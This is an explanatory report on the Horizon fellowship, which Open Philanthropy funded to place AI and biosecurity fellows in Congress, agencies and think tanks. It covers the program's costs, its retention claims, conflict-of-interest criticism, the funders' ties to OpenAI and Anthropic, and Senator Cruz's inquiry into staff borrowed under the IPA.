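The Horizon fellowship grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist on the center's founding team, studied the AI workforce there and helped recruit staff. Some of the people he met in 2019 knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire a policy specialist and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot tried to help the technical people find another way into policy but knew of few programs for them, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

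Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no charity that could receive donations. Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to pilot a fellowship under its own name, with him running it. Fifteen fellows took up posts in 2022. After one cycle, Zwetsloot moved the program to the new Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped launch with grants, and became the institute's executive director.

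Open Philanthropy listed ten of the first 15 fellows under AI and five under biosecurity. Of the 15, ten went to think tanks, including Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Three went to the executive branch, one each to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. Only two went to Congress, though congressional placements later drew more criticism than any other part of the program.

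### One fellow's route to the Senate

Julia Pan was one of the two. She had worked at Dcode, a startup accelerator, where she helped technology companies sell to the federal government. She had also researched AI ethics at the Berkman Klein Center and worked as a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. Applicants to the congressional track were expected to have several years of professional experience. A graduate degree was preferred but not required, and Pan had a bachelor's degree in cognitive science.

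Applicants for the first class had to send a résumé, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation by September 15, 2021. Outside advisers helped assess the applicants. Horizon now uses written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its call for the 2027 class in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

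Under Open Philanthropy's plan for 2022, successful applicants seeking congressional placements trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, in a program run with a partner institution, and were paid from the first day. Those seeking placements at agencies and think tanks trained remotely for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, which let them keep their jobs, and came to Washington for one weekend. They practiced writing for policymakers and learned how federal institutions work. Horizon now trains all its fellows part-time from January to March.

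Candidates then had to find a host office. Those seeking a place in Congress had three weeks, and the others had two months. The program's staff introduced candidates to hiring managers, commented on their applications and coached them for interviews, but candidates had to secure their own placements. Pan matched with the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science.

Open Philanthropy expected few candidates to fail to find a host office, because similar programs had far more interested offices than fellows. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. Host offices do not pay fellows' salaries, which helps explain the demand.

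Horizon has often reported a placement rate of 100 percent, and in its 2027 call it gives the rate as "nearly 100%." Under the 2021 rules, a candidate officially became a fellow only after finding a host, and anyone who didn't find one in time left the program, so every fellow had a placement by definition. The rate is informative only if it includes everyone who began the training.

Open Philanthropy paid some of the 2022 fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required. Horizon now pays the salaries. The interview with Zwetsloot, the 2027 call and *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a summary on an effective altruism website, show that Horizon has raised salaries since 2023.

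| Year | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | | *2026 Horizon Fellowship* |
| 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | Binghamton University |

In addition to these base salaries, a fellow in the 2027 class can receive up to $23,000 for benefits, professional development and moving costs. Junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, first spend six months at a think tank, and the others spend 12.

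Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he tried to set salaries high enough not to deter people, but low enough not to attract those who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The standard salary has since risen by 24 percent. The senior track, new for 2027, is for people with 12 or more years of experience, who may advise senior decision-makers.

During the placement, the host office supervises the fellow and assigns the work. Horizon offers career advice and checks in occasionally. Fellows can change hosts for the second year, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress.

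In October 2023 an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and research. By then the committee had hired the fellow full-time. The aide did not name the fellow, but Pan was the only member of the first class placed there.

### What a fellow cost, and who pays now

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow. Each fellow earned much less than that, because the total also covered host grants and running costs.

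At 2023 salaries, a year's pay for the 11 regular fellows and six months' pay for the four junior fellows would have come to roughly $1.3 million (11 × $105,000 + 4 × $35,000), or about 45 percent of the total. Health benefits, moving costs, training, administration and host grants would account for the rest. Second terms probably cost extra. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said in 2023 that the organization's total spending on fellows would depend partly on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend.

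Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Besides Open Philanthropy, its early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot said Horizon would need many donors to last. He did not answer when a Politico reporter asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Using tax filings, Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which $11.8 million, or 39 percent, came from Good Ventures. Another $17.4 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and two managers of donor-advised funds, and some or all of it may have followed Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's funding could therefore be anywhere from 39 percent to nearly all.

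### How much do the retention figures show?

Horizon's classes have more than doubled in size. In a 2026 job notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35, its largest class so far. The three classes between the first and that one therefore averaged about 22 fellows. Past hosts include the White House, the Commerce and State departments, the military research agency DARPA and the House committee on China. A separate Horizon program places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

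Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, and reported that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's later claims are slightly weaker. It wrote in the 2026 job notice that "a large majority" of former fellows stay in such careers, and in its 2027 call that over 90 percent move to full-time policy and government jobs.

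Those jobs can include posts at think tanks, so the 90 percent figure does not show how many former fellows work for the government. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* repeats the figure but describes it as the share who moved to full-time government jobs.

A high retention rate would be expected even if the fellowship had changed nobody's career. People apply because they want to work in policy, and Zwetsloot said that the program has to select people willing to accept public-sector salaries in the long run. Some were already in the field. Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to have no policy experience, but at least five of the first 15 had some:

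- Joseph Keller had handled congressional relations for the American Psychological Association and had already been a policy fellow at the National Science Foundation.
- Jess Rogers had worked on arms control at the State Department.
- Katarina Watney had run programs to reduce biological and chemical threats as a government contractor.
- Aurelia Attal-Juncqua had been a program officer at the National Academies.
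- Krystal Jackson had been a fellow on CSET's cybersecurity and AI project, where Open Philanthropy then placed her again.

Horizon's effect on policy careers depends on how many fellows would have left policy, or never entered it, without the program. Suppose that all of them stay and that 60 percent would have done so anyway. The program then adds 40 careers for every 100 fellows, and at the 2022 cost of $191,000 per fellow, each added career costs about $478,000. If only 20 percent would have stayed anyway, the cost falls to about $239,000. Nobody has published the real percentage. Horizon could estimate it by comparing the careers of its fellows with those of applicants it almost accepted.

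Founders Pledge acknowledged that it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on fellows' careers with confidence. It interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, though the fellows had reason to be grateful to Horizon and could not know what they would have done without it.

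Fellows who stay in policy do not necessarily improve it. When asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot mentioned a fellow who had helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask program, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He expected most of the benefits to be vaguer and take longer, such as having more people in government who can answer questions about new technology.

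### Where fellows worked in October 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and all three had a Horizon fellow, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Host | Fellow's field | What was publicly known about the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senator Martin Heinrich, Democrat | AI | Attended a Senate AI forum; worked under senior aides |
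| Senator Mike Rounds, Republican | AI | Attended the same forum; the office did not comment |
| Senator Todd Young, Republican | Biosecurity | Mainly supported Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | AI | The office would not say whether the fellow worked on AI licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI | Worked on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
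| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act; later hired |
| Defense, Homeland Security and State departments | AI | No duties reported |

Senators met with technology executives and researchers at the September forum, which was closed to the press. Politico identified the two fellows from photographs taken inside. Their attendance shows that they had access to important discussions, but does not show that they spoke or influenced anyone.

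The most sensitive placement was in Blumenthal's office. He and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed that companies should need a license to work on advanced AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A spokesperson said that Blumenthal made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry.

Politico reported that fellows appeared to have direct roles in writing AI bills. It based this partly on Open Philanthropy's description of the congressional track, which listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues" among the duties. Legislative staff ordinarily do such work, and Politico did not identify a clause that a fellow had written.

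### Should a funder with policy goals pay legislative staff?

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), said that fellows should not work on issues in which the organization paying for their fellowship has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where the backers might gain. He called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest and described the fellows as staff of the AI industry, because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

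Levine denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. He also said that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern with catastrophic risk. His first point addresses only the financial half of Stretton's objection, since a foundation can want a particular policy without expecting to profit from it.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue policy goals. He said Horizon took no policy positions, did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and let fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows worked on. He also said it would refuse donors who seemed to be funding the fellowship to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy could probably meet that standard, because it wanted more people in government who understood AI and did not need to back a particular bill to get them. But it chose AI and biosecurity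 because of its own views about which dangers matter most, and a fellowship limited to those subjects gets them more staff time in Congress than they would otherwise have.

Stretton's rule would also be hard to apply evenly. Almost every foundation that pays for a fellow cares about the fellow's subject, and a strict version of the rule might stop a science charity from sponsoring a scientist who works on research budgets. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) expressly includes people on foundation fellowships in its definition of a fellow. The committee makes the supervising senator responsible for judging whether a program mainly educates the fellow or mainly supplies the office with labor.

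That test is awkward for Horizon because its supporters defend it by pointing out that Congress lacks technical staff, and Zwetsloot has described its purpose as filling "talent needs." The more an office depends on a fellow to do its work, the harder it is to argue that the placement is mainly educational.

Congress has also enforced its rules poorly. Stretton's organization found several fellows working on issues directly linked to their employers, and about 17 percent of the Senate forms it examined omitted the fellow's earnings. It reviewed 630 more forms in 2018 and found similar conflicts, according to POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. These problems predate Horizon, but they give reason to doubt that the ethics committees were watching Horizon's fellows closely.

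David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a foundation that only appeared independent.

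The Senate's paperwork gives his concern some support. In its *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), the Senate Ethics Committee asks for the name and address of the organization that pays the fellow, so a supervisor could truthfully enter Horizon without mentioning its donors. For the first class, however, Open Philanthropy published every fellow's name and host alongside the amount of its grant, so the connection was public.

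### Did the program favor people who agreed with its funder?

Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico then found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, describing the kinds of candidates the fellowship would consider, including people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." In the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's web page on the fellowship no longer contained this language by October 2023.

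The preference was public in 2021, since Open Philanthropy's call had invited people with an interest in, or knowledge of, the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. The wording does not prove that the program tested beliefs, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and conclude that they are small. But the wording would have attracted people who already took the risks seriously and put off some who thought the subject was a distraction.

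The 15 fellows in the first class had mixed backgrounds. At least three had worked at institutes known for research on extreme risks: Di Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jassi Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had organized for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023 to draw attention to AI's existing harms to civil rights. Neither of the two congressional fellows listed work at an institute devoted to extreme risks.

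Levine said that even while Horizon's founders were consultants, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." No one has produced evidence against this. However, under the 2021 terms, a fellow could stay for a second term only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. There is no public record of Open Philanthropy refusing anyone, and the transfer to Horizon ended the arrangement.

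The host offices mostly answered that elected officials and senior staff were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy and senior aides always supervised the fellow. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. These are reasonable answers to the charge that fellows were making policy, but they are less convincing on subtler influence. An office that takes a fellow because it lacks expertise may have nobody who can check the fellow's technical advice.

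### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organizations pay for technology fellows in Congress. They named TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has placed fellows in government for about 50 years.

Travis Moore founded TechCongress after working for Representative Henry Waxman. When he had to form a position on a cybersecurity bill, he found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions. He turned to a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable." LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman funded the program's launch. Moore later stopped taking corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023).

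TechCongress also looks for generalists. Moore said it was a "red flag" if an applicant wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Horizon instead recruits people for expertise in a particular technology. Horizon's fellows may know more about AI when they arrive, but TechCongress is harder to accuse of letting a donor's favorite subject determine who comes to Congress.

AAAS gets most of the money for its main program from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. In 2023 it added six AI fellows under a different arrangement. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, suggested the idea to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July. Mundie then asked friends in the industry for money, and the fellows were working in the Senate by October.

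| Program | Where fellows work | Number of fellows | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon | Congress, agencies, think tanks | 35 in 2026 | Good Ventures and other donors |
| TechCongress | Congress | 15 in 2026 | Foundations |
| AAAS, main program | Congress, agencies | More than 270 in 2023 | Mostly government, foundations and nonprofits |
| AAAS, AI fellows | Senate | 6 in 2023 | About 35 percent from technology companies |

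The companies were Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. AAAS said none of them could influence who became a fellow or where the fellow worked. Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The conflict is more direct than Horizon's because these companies sell products that the fellows' offices might regulate, whereas Open Philanthropy does not. Heinrich and Rounds each had an AAAS fellow and a Horizon fellow at the same time.

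Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 toward the AI fellows. Zwetsloot said the money came from "leftover general funds" and that Congress urgently needed AI expertise.

Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought it was unethical for companies to attach their names to fellows, as Google and Facebook had done with two fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. But he considered programs such as TechCongress and AAAS a valuable stopgap while Congress would not pay for its own experts. His organization had received an Open Philanthropy grant that June and has hosted Horizon fellows, so he had some stake in the debate.

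Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, objected that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Moore's figures show that fellows often do not choose to leave. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could, which Moore blamed on tight budgets. Horizon's figure of over 90 percent is not comparable because it counts jobs across government and policy.

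Zwetsloot said he hoped that programs like his would one day be unnecessary because the government would employ enough experts itself. So far, the programs have continued or expanded. AAAS offered a dedicated AI group in Congress for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), and TechCongress announced in *Where They're Serving* that it placed its 16th group of fellows in 2026.

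## Staff moves, ties to AI companies and the criticism they drew

Jason Matheny has worked in almost every part of this network. He ran CSET, then worked in the Biden White House before becoming head of RAND. He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In September 2023 he joined a trust that helps choose the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

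Other senior people also moved between research, government and AI companies.

| Person | Funder and institutes | Government | AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | CSET, 2019 to 2021; RAND since July 2022 | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | Anthropic's trust, September to December 2023 |
| Ben Buchanan | Head of CSET's CyberAI project | White House, from 2021 | |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy; CSET since 2019 | | OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023 |
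| Remco Zwetsloot | CSET, from 2019; Horizon since 2022 | | |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | | Anthropic's board, until May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | | OpenAI's board, 2017 to 2021; Anthropic employee by February 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017 | US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 | OpenAI researcher; Anthropic's trust, until April 2024 |

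Think tank staff often enter government and later return. Pirate Wires looked at where 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI policy went next. Most of the senior ones went to universities and think tanks, while some joined the AI industry. The careers in the table drew more criticism than most because Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, Horizon and several RAND programs, and two of its own leaders had sat on the boards of companies that new AI rules would affect.

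Someone on an AI company's board could still oppose its management. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 while working at CSET. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and she left the board when he returned a few days later.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Under the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

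Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it cared more about its partnership with OpenAI than about what the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the result far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend.

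Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped including such disclosures in most of its public grant descriptions.

The $30 million did not buy shares in OpenAI, and Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own no stake in the company, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In October 2023 Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

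Some effective altruists later worried that the grant had helped build a company that made AI more dangerous. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had discussed the question with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would have existed without the grant but would have had to raise money sooner. Another wondered whether it would have run out of money before it was successful enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft.

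### Ties to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where he is chief executive and she is president. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. By October 2023 Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, was one of Anthropic's four directors.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But directors owe legal duties to their company, so they can have a conflict of interest without owning shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's directors may weigh the public interest against stockholders' interests because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. As a director, Muehlhauser still had duties to Anthropic while he recommended grants to groups that were proposing rules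 for the whole AI industry. No public evidence shows that he chose a grant to help Anthropic.

Matheny's role was less direct. He was one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who also included Christiano, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said in October 2023 that Matheny's seat had gone through a conflict-of-interest review.

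Matheny left the trust that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). About five months later, Anthropic announced Jay Kreps, apparently the first director the trust chose. Stein-Perlman doubted that the trustees had much power, since a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

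Some of these ties have since ended. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024 to focus on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. None of the directors Anthropic listed in April 2026 worked for Open Philanthropy. But Anthropic had hired Karnofsky by February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on his new job. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, had joined the trust, so it again included the head of a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded.

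Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." Forbes estimated the stake was worth $500 million in mid-November 2025. It later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8 percent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion in its stock market debut, at which 0.8 percent would be worth $12 billion. The couple have not named the nonprofit. Moskovitz said the shares were "entirely in our foundation," and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said they had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

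After the transfer, the couple no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy still does. If the nonprofit spends its gains on AI policy, the groups described here could have more money whenever Anthropic's share price rises. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass made a similar argument about METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, in a post with nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped to support METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos did not check his claims. METR says that no company has ever paid it for an assessment that names the company, although AI companies give it free use of their models for testing.

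### Did the network serve the companies' interests?

The most specific version of this charge concerned licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that few companies could meet the license requirements, so the rule would protect the ones that already dominated the market. She expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed that limits on who could do "risky" AI work would favor the leading companies.

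People at organizations funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting licensing. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post, and that Paul Scharre of CNAS also supported it. RAND's Jeff Alstott wrote a detailed proposal and said in an April 2023 email that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He told the recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the proposal was not final.

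Levine denied that licensing would help the big companies. He argued that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs only on companies with vast resources and leave startups and independent researchers free to build less dangerous systems. Many AI experts disagreed with him, according to Politico.

The answer depends partly on which competitors we have in mind. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year and only companies training the most expensive models need one. A startup that builds small models pays nothing, as Levine said. But a startup that wants to catch up with OpenAI must eventually pay the same $10 million, which is 1 percent of spending for a company that spends $1 billion a year and 10 percent for one that spends $100 million. The rule could help small companies that stay small while making it harder for any of them to challenge the leaders. Congress never enacted the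 licensing plan, so nobody could measure the size of this effect.

Even if licensing would have helped the leading companies, that would not prove that its supporters intended to. Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic and none in OpenAI. The people at RAND and CNAS who promoted licensing therefore disagreed with a founder of the one leading AI company in which their funder had invested. This is hard to explain if the aim was to make Moskovitz richer, although a company can profit from a rule that one of its founders dislikes.

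Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many effective altruists think a few closely watched AI developers would be safer than many. This belief is a simpler explanation for supporting licensing than a profit motive, but it might also make people too willing to accept a concentrated industry, which was the outcome that worried Raji.

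In 2023, Moskovitz responded to the suspicion about his motives by pledging to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. He said he had invested for the same reason he funded nonprofits, to make AI safer. The transfer in 2025 made the pledge more credible. Neither the pledge nor the transfer addresses Raji's objection to licensing, since a bad rule would do the same damage whatever its supporters planned to do with their profits.

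### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian also thought the network was pushing Congress toward the wrong problems. Raji said the emphasis on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing," in which AI was already producing biased results, spreading misinformation and weakening privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the fear of an AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely it was and how anyone knew. He also thought Congress would give AI only one burst of attention, so time spent on distant risks would take time away from existing ones.

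Some lawmakers noticed the imbalance. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who thought catastrophic risks deserved attention, told Politico that very few of the people who came to him about AI asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias. At a House hearing in October 2023, Representative Valerie Foushee complained that the debate tended to become "fixated on dramatic existential risks."

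Funding may also have changed what researchers chose to study. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to work on global catastrophic risks to win more money from Open Philanthropy. The center denied that its work was directed at existential threats and said it had studied large-scale biological dangers long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Two other biosecurity researchers criticized the movement only anonymously, because groups linked to it funded their employers. Anonymous complaints are hard to check, but if researchers fear losing their funding, some criticism probably goes unvoiced.

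RAND and CSET both replied that they could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time, and the range of CSET's publications supports this. But a center with a broad research program can still be heard in Congress mostly on one subject. Politico reported that Alstott and CSET's Dewey Murdick discussed AI's long-term risks at a Senate hearing in September 2023, and the senators' remarks it quoted afterwards were about mass destruction.

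Berger defended the choice of subject by saying that critics had called Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics speculative before COVID, and that data on catastrophes that have not happened yet is always limited. Both points are reasonable, but they would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster, so we cannot use them to decide how much of Congress's time AI catastrophes should get.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation rejected the idea of a deliberate distraction and said that people worried about AI safety were sincere. He thought Washington could deal with both kinds of risk, but called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI. Open Philanthropy had funded his organization's work on AI safety that year. His comment about facial recognition gives Raji some support, because it shows that at least one prominent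 ally of the movement wanted lawmakers to spend less time on a harm she considered urgent.

The two sides also disagreed about evidence. Raji dismissed a study of chatbots and biological weapons by researchers Open Philanthropy had funded, because people could find the same information through Google. RAND's experiment with 2023 models partly supported her view, but it is too old to show whether biological risks deserve attention now.

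The charge that the network narrowed the policy agenda is more plausible than the charge that it worked for AI companies, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted officials to take catastrophic risk more seriously. It is much harder to show that work on present harms suffered as a result. Public interest in AI grew sharply after ChatGPT, so Congress could have spent more time on both subjects. Senator Cory Booker attended the civil rights groups' Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023. Raji thought these groups were far behind in money and organization, which would be true even if Open Philanthropy had drawn no attention away from them.

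### Ted Cruz's letters about borrowed staff

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz opened a formal inquiry into the alleged company influence. He wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation about staff they had borrowed under the IPA. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on the letters a week later.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required more than 100 actions. The White House said that agencies had finished all those due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Cruz pointed to the small number of hires and suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest of the work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He mentioned other possible explanations, such as extra duties for existing employees, but gave no evidence that would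 rule them out.

Cruz then argued that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside." One of his two main examples was Moskovitz, who he said was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. He cited a New York Post article. The example was weak support for a claim about large AI companies, since Moskovitz was a philanthropist with a small stake in one of them. Cruz also named two officials who had previously worked for AI companies, Christiano and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, but did not claim that either had come through the IPA.

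His other example, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, fits the charge better. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office. Schmidt had invested in several AI companies, including one that sold to the military. Venkatasubramanian said that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt, but Schmidt had more money at stake in companies that dealt directly with the government.

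Cruz's request for information was stronger than his accusation. He asked the National Science Foundation to list everyone it had borrowed, with their titles, offices and AI duties, and to provide the signed agreements. The agency had requested money for 1,630 IPA positions without saying which organizations the people came from, and it had not answered earlier questions from his staff. Congress could not easily get the information elsewhere, because the Office of Personnel Management had no complete record of IPA assignments.

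All four agencies had until July 15 to reply. Cruz later questioned RAND about its role in the executive order. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the British nonprofit Centre for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, should have registered as foreign agents.

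### Ben Buchanan's appointment

The Washington Examiner obtained records of one IPA appointment under the Freedom of Information Act and made them public in April 2026 in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The records showed that Matheny, while working in the White House, had used the IPA to bring in Buchanan from CSET and assigned him to help develop the administration's AI policies.

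Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers covered the cost. Cruz was worried about a different arrangement, in which an outside donor pays for an official and the agency gets free labor.

A better reason for concern is that Matheny recruited from CSET, the center he had just left. Saif Khan also moved from there to the National Security Council a month after Matheny entered the White House, although the Examiner did not report who hired him. CSET had few rivals in this field, so an official who needed that expertise might well have hired the same people without knowing them. But officials who hire former colleagues may hear fewer opposing views.

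The Examiner connected the appointment to Anthropic through the controls on chip exports to China. Buchanan played a leading part in designing them, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Anthropic's interests were probably not behind the policy, because CSET staff had been calling for tighter controls since February 2020, before Anthropic's first funding round. More likely, CSET and Anthropic agreed about China and AI for similar reasons.

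The Examiner cautioned that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean the center or its donors had dictated their views. It noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, though this can still give wealthy people's preferences more weight in policy debates. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

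## RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI

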